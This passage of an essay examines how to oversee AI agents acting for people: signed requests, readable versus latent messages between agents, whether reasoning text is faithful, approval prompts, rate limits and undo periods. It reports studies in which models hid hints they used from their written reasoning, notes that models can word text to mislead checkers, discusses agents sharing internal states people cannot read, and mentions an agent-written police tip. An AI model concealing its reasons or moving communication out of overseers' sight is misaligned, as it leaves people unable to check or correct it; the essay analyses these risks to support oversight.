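A signed request would have let the website refuse the tip, or at least given the police a company to call, though it wouldn't have stopped the model from writing the tip. The police could have asked Anthropic about it the same day, and Anthropic could have searched its records for that request without waiting to discover the problem itself.

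Tip lines also show why the burden of identification should fall on machines. Witnesses may be frightened, and many will speak only anonymously, so the police can't demand proof of identity from everyone to catch the occasional agent. A ban on automated tips could also do some harm, since a witness who writes poor English might use an agent to fill in the form. The police could accept such tips but mark them as machine-written and ask for a way to reach the witness.

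### Messages people can read

People can know which company runs an agent without knowing what the agent has agreed to do. In *Agentic Web*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) expect people to state a goal and leave the work to agents that negotiate with other agents. Most of what matters to those people would then happen in messages they never see.

Those messages could be in ordinary language, but Chang and colleagues object that it takes models a lot of computation to process and often leads to errors. In their protocol, agents use ordinary language to agree on a data format, then switch to that format. A compact format can still be readable. A message with the fields *maximum price: £80* and *refundable: yes* is shorter than a polite paragraph and easier to check.

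A more radical alternative is for agents to communicate without words. A language model represents what it has read as long lists of numbers. To send a written message, it has to convert this internal state into text one token at a time, and the receiving model has to convert the text back into numbers. If the receiving model can use the sender's internal state directly, neither conversion is needed, and the receiver also gets whatever a written summary would have left out.

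Two research teams reported gains in late 2025 from letting models share internal states instead of text. Fu and colleagues, in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to translate one model's stored calculations into a form another could use. Accuracy was roughly 3 to 5 percent higher than when the models exchanged text, and the models answered about twice as fast. Zou and colleagues, in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, let agents share internal states without extra training. They reported accuracy up to 14.6 percent higher than the comparison systems, and answers about four times as fast.

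The speed gains are plausible, since a model generating 50 tokens a second takes 40 seconds to write a 2,000-token message. The accuracy gains are less certain to carry over. Both teams used fairly small models, and their test questions had known answers, unlike a booking that depends on a customer's vague preferences.

These methods also require access to both models' internals, which companies rarely give each other, so they are most likely to spread among agents that one company runs. Agents from rival companies will probably keep writing to each other, if only because each side will want a record of what the other promised.

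When agents exchange messages that people can't read, people lose the ability to check them. Suppose one agent reads a lease and another decides whether to sign. If the first writes that the tenant can leave after six months, but the lease requires twelve, anyone can find the mistake by comparing the message with the lease. If the first passes on thousands of numbers instead, an investigator can see that the second agent signed but not what it had been told, and a tenant who complained would have no message to quote.

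Even readable messages may go unread. If five agents each send 20 messages of 200 words on a single task, a person would need about 80 minutes to read all 20,000 words. Spot checks can easily miss failures. If ten tasks in a thousand go wrong and a reviewer reads the messages from a random 5 percent of tasks, there is a 60 percent chance that the sample includes none of the ten. A readable record is mainly useful later, when somebody knows which task went wrong and wants to find out why.

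Chang and colleagues' design encrypts messages so that a third party forwarding them can't read them. This protects privacy, but it means the agents' owners have to keep the records themselves. A sensible rule would require both owners to keep a copy for as long as a customer can dispute the transaction.

### Whether the text is a faithful account

A readable message can still misdescribe why an agent acted. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models questions with a hint at the answer and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent of the time.

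These models are old by late 2026, and the test concerned a model's notes to itself, not its messages to another agent. Messages may be more reliable in one respect, because the receiving agent has only the message to go on. If the message is "buy the 9:15" and the second agent buys the 9:15, the text carried the instruction. It is much less certain that the reasons given for choosing the 9:15 are the real ones. Models can sometimes word their text in ways that mislead whoever is checking it.

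Checkers should therefore rely most on statements they can compare with something outside the model, such as a price, a time or a clause in a contract. Explanations are still useful as leads. This isn't a strong case for giving up text, since internal states don't come with a truthful explanation either, and people can't read them. A company that needs the speed could let its agents share internal states while they search and require a plain record of each commitment they make to someone outside. That would lose little time, because most of the work comes before the commitment.

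### When a confirmation protects anyone

Even a clear record is little help if a person reads it only after the money is gone. The usual remedy is for the agent to ask for confirmation before it acts. This works best when the agent asks rarely and the person can judge what to answer.

People have long ignored many computer warnings, but not all of them. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. They clicked through fewer than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and phishing sites. The design of a warning probably matters, although the two browsers also had different users.

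Something similar may be happening with agents. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93 percent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but someone who has just approved thirty requests in a row is unlikely to study the next one.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 500 is a mistake, or one every ten days. If its user reads a tenth of the requests carefully, nine mistakes in ten get through. Now suppose the agent asks only about the five actions a day that are hard to undo, and the user reads 80 percent of those requests carefully. If mistakes are equally common in every kind of action, the user now catches 8 percent of all mistakes, down from 10 percent, but 80 percent of the ones that are hard to undo, up from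 10 percent.

An approval request should also state the details of the booking. If it reads "Pay £94, no refund, arrives 10:20" instead of "Proceed with booking?", a traveller who needs to arrive by ten can notice the problem. Those details should come from the shop's checkout, not the agent's summary, because an agent that has misunderstood the fare will describe it wrongly when it asks for approval.

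Waiting for a user's confirmation causes delay. An agent working overnight may get no answer until morning, and by then the cheap seats may be gone. Users who tire of this will give the agent blanket permission, which a company can then cite when something goes wrong, so the confirmation protects the company more than the customer. A spending limit is often better. A traveller who allows up to £100 for a refundable ticket has made a real decision, and the agent needs to ask again only if it can't stay within that limit.

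### Limits on the rate of requests

Confirmations protect the agent's user, while rate limits mostly protect everyone else. If police staff can read 200 tips a day, an agent that sends one every second uses up the day's capacity in under four minutes. People with real information then have to wait behind the agent's tips. A rate limit keeps tips arriving at a pace the staff can handle.

A rate limit works only if the site can recognise a returning sender. Otherwise, an operator allowed ten requests a minute could create a thousand identities and send ten thousand. Signatures are therefore useful even where the agent's name doesn't matter. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a public card on which an operator states its agent's purpose and expected request rate, so a site could notice when the agent far exceeds that rate.

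A limit on each operator can also be unfair. If one company's agents serve 10,000 customers and a site allows the company 100 requests a minute, each customer gets one request every 100 minutes, while someone who runs their own agent gets all 100 every minute. Limiting each logged-in customer instead would be fairer in a shop, but it wouldn't help on a site that lets people stay anonymous.

Rate limits don't stop a single harmful request, such as the Philadelphia tip, which was one message. Rate limits also don't give people time to think unless the delays are long enough for a person to use. A pause of a tenth of a second between orders, like an exchange's speed bump, helps other machines more than it helps people.

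### Time to undo

An undo period is less work for users than a confirmation, because they only have to act when the agent makes a mistake. Gmail lets users cancel an email for up to 30 seconds after they press send. EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, with exceptions such as hotel bookings for fixed dates. An agent's user could have the same rights to cancel what the agent does, and could find out about a mistaken order from the receipt.

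Whether that helps depends on how quickly the user notices the mistake. If users take three days on average to notice, and the chance of noticing is the same at every moment, the probability of noticing within *T* days is 1 − exp(−*T*/3). Users would notice about 1 percent of mistakes within a one-hour window and 99 percent within a 14-day window. A thirty-second window is useful to a person who has just seen their own typing error, but almost useless to someone whose agent sent the email while they slept. The window should start when the person learns of the action, or the agent should send a summary early enough to leave them time to object.

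Some actions can't wait or can't be reversed. A recipient can't forget a confidential email, and withdrawing a tip to the police doesn't undo the questioning it led to. A later action can also make an earlier one harder to undo. If an agent books a flight with free cancellation and then a hotel without it, the traveller can no longer cancel the trip without losing the price of the hotel. An agent should leave the irreversible step until last and ask for confirmation before taking it.

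Sellers could also fairly object that if cancelling is free and effortless, an agent could reserve 20 hotel rooms and cancel 19 the day before. People could always do this, but few had the patience. Hotels would respond by ending free cancellation for everybody, including guests who book for themselves. A small deposit, or a cap on the number of rooms a customer can hold per night, would discourage the practice and still leave time to correct an honest mistake. The cap would again require the hotel to know which customer each agent was acting for.
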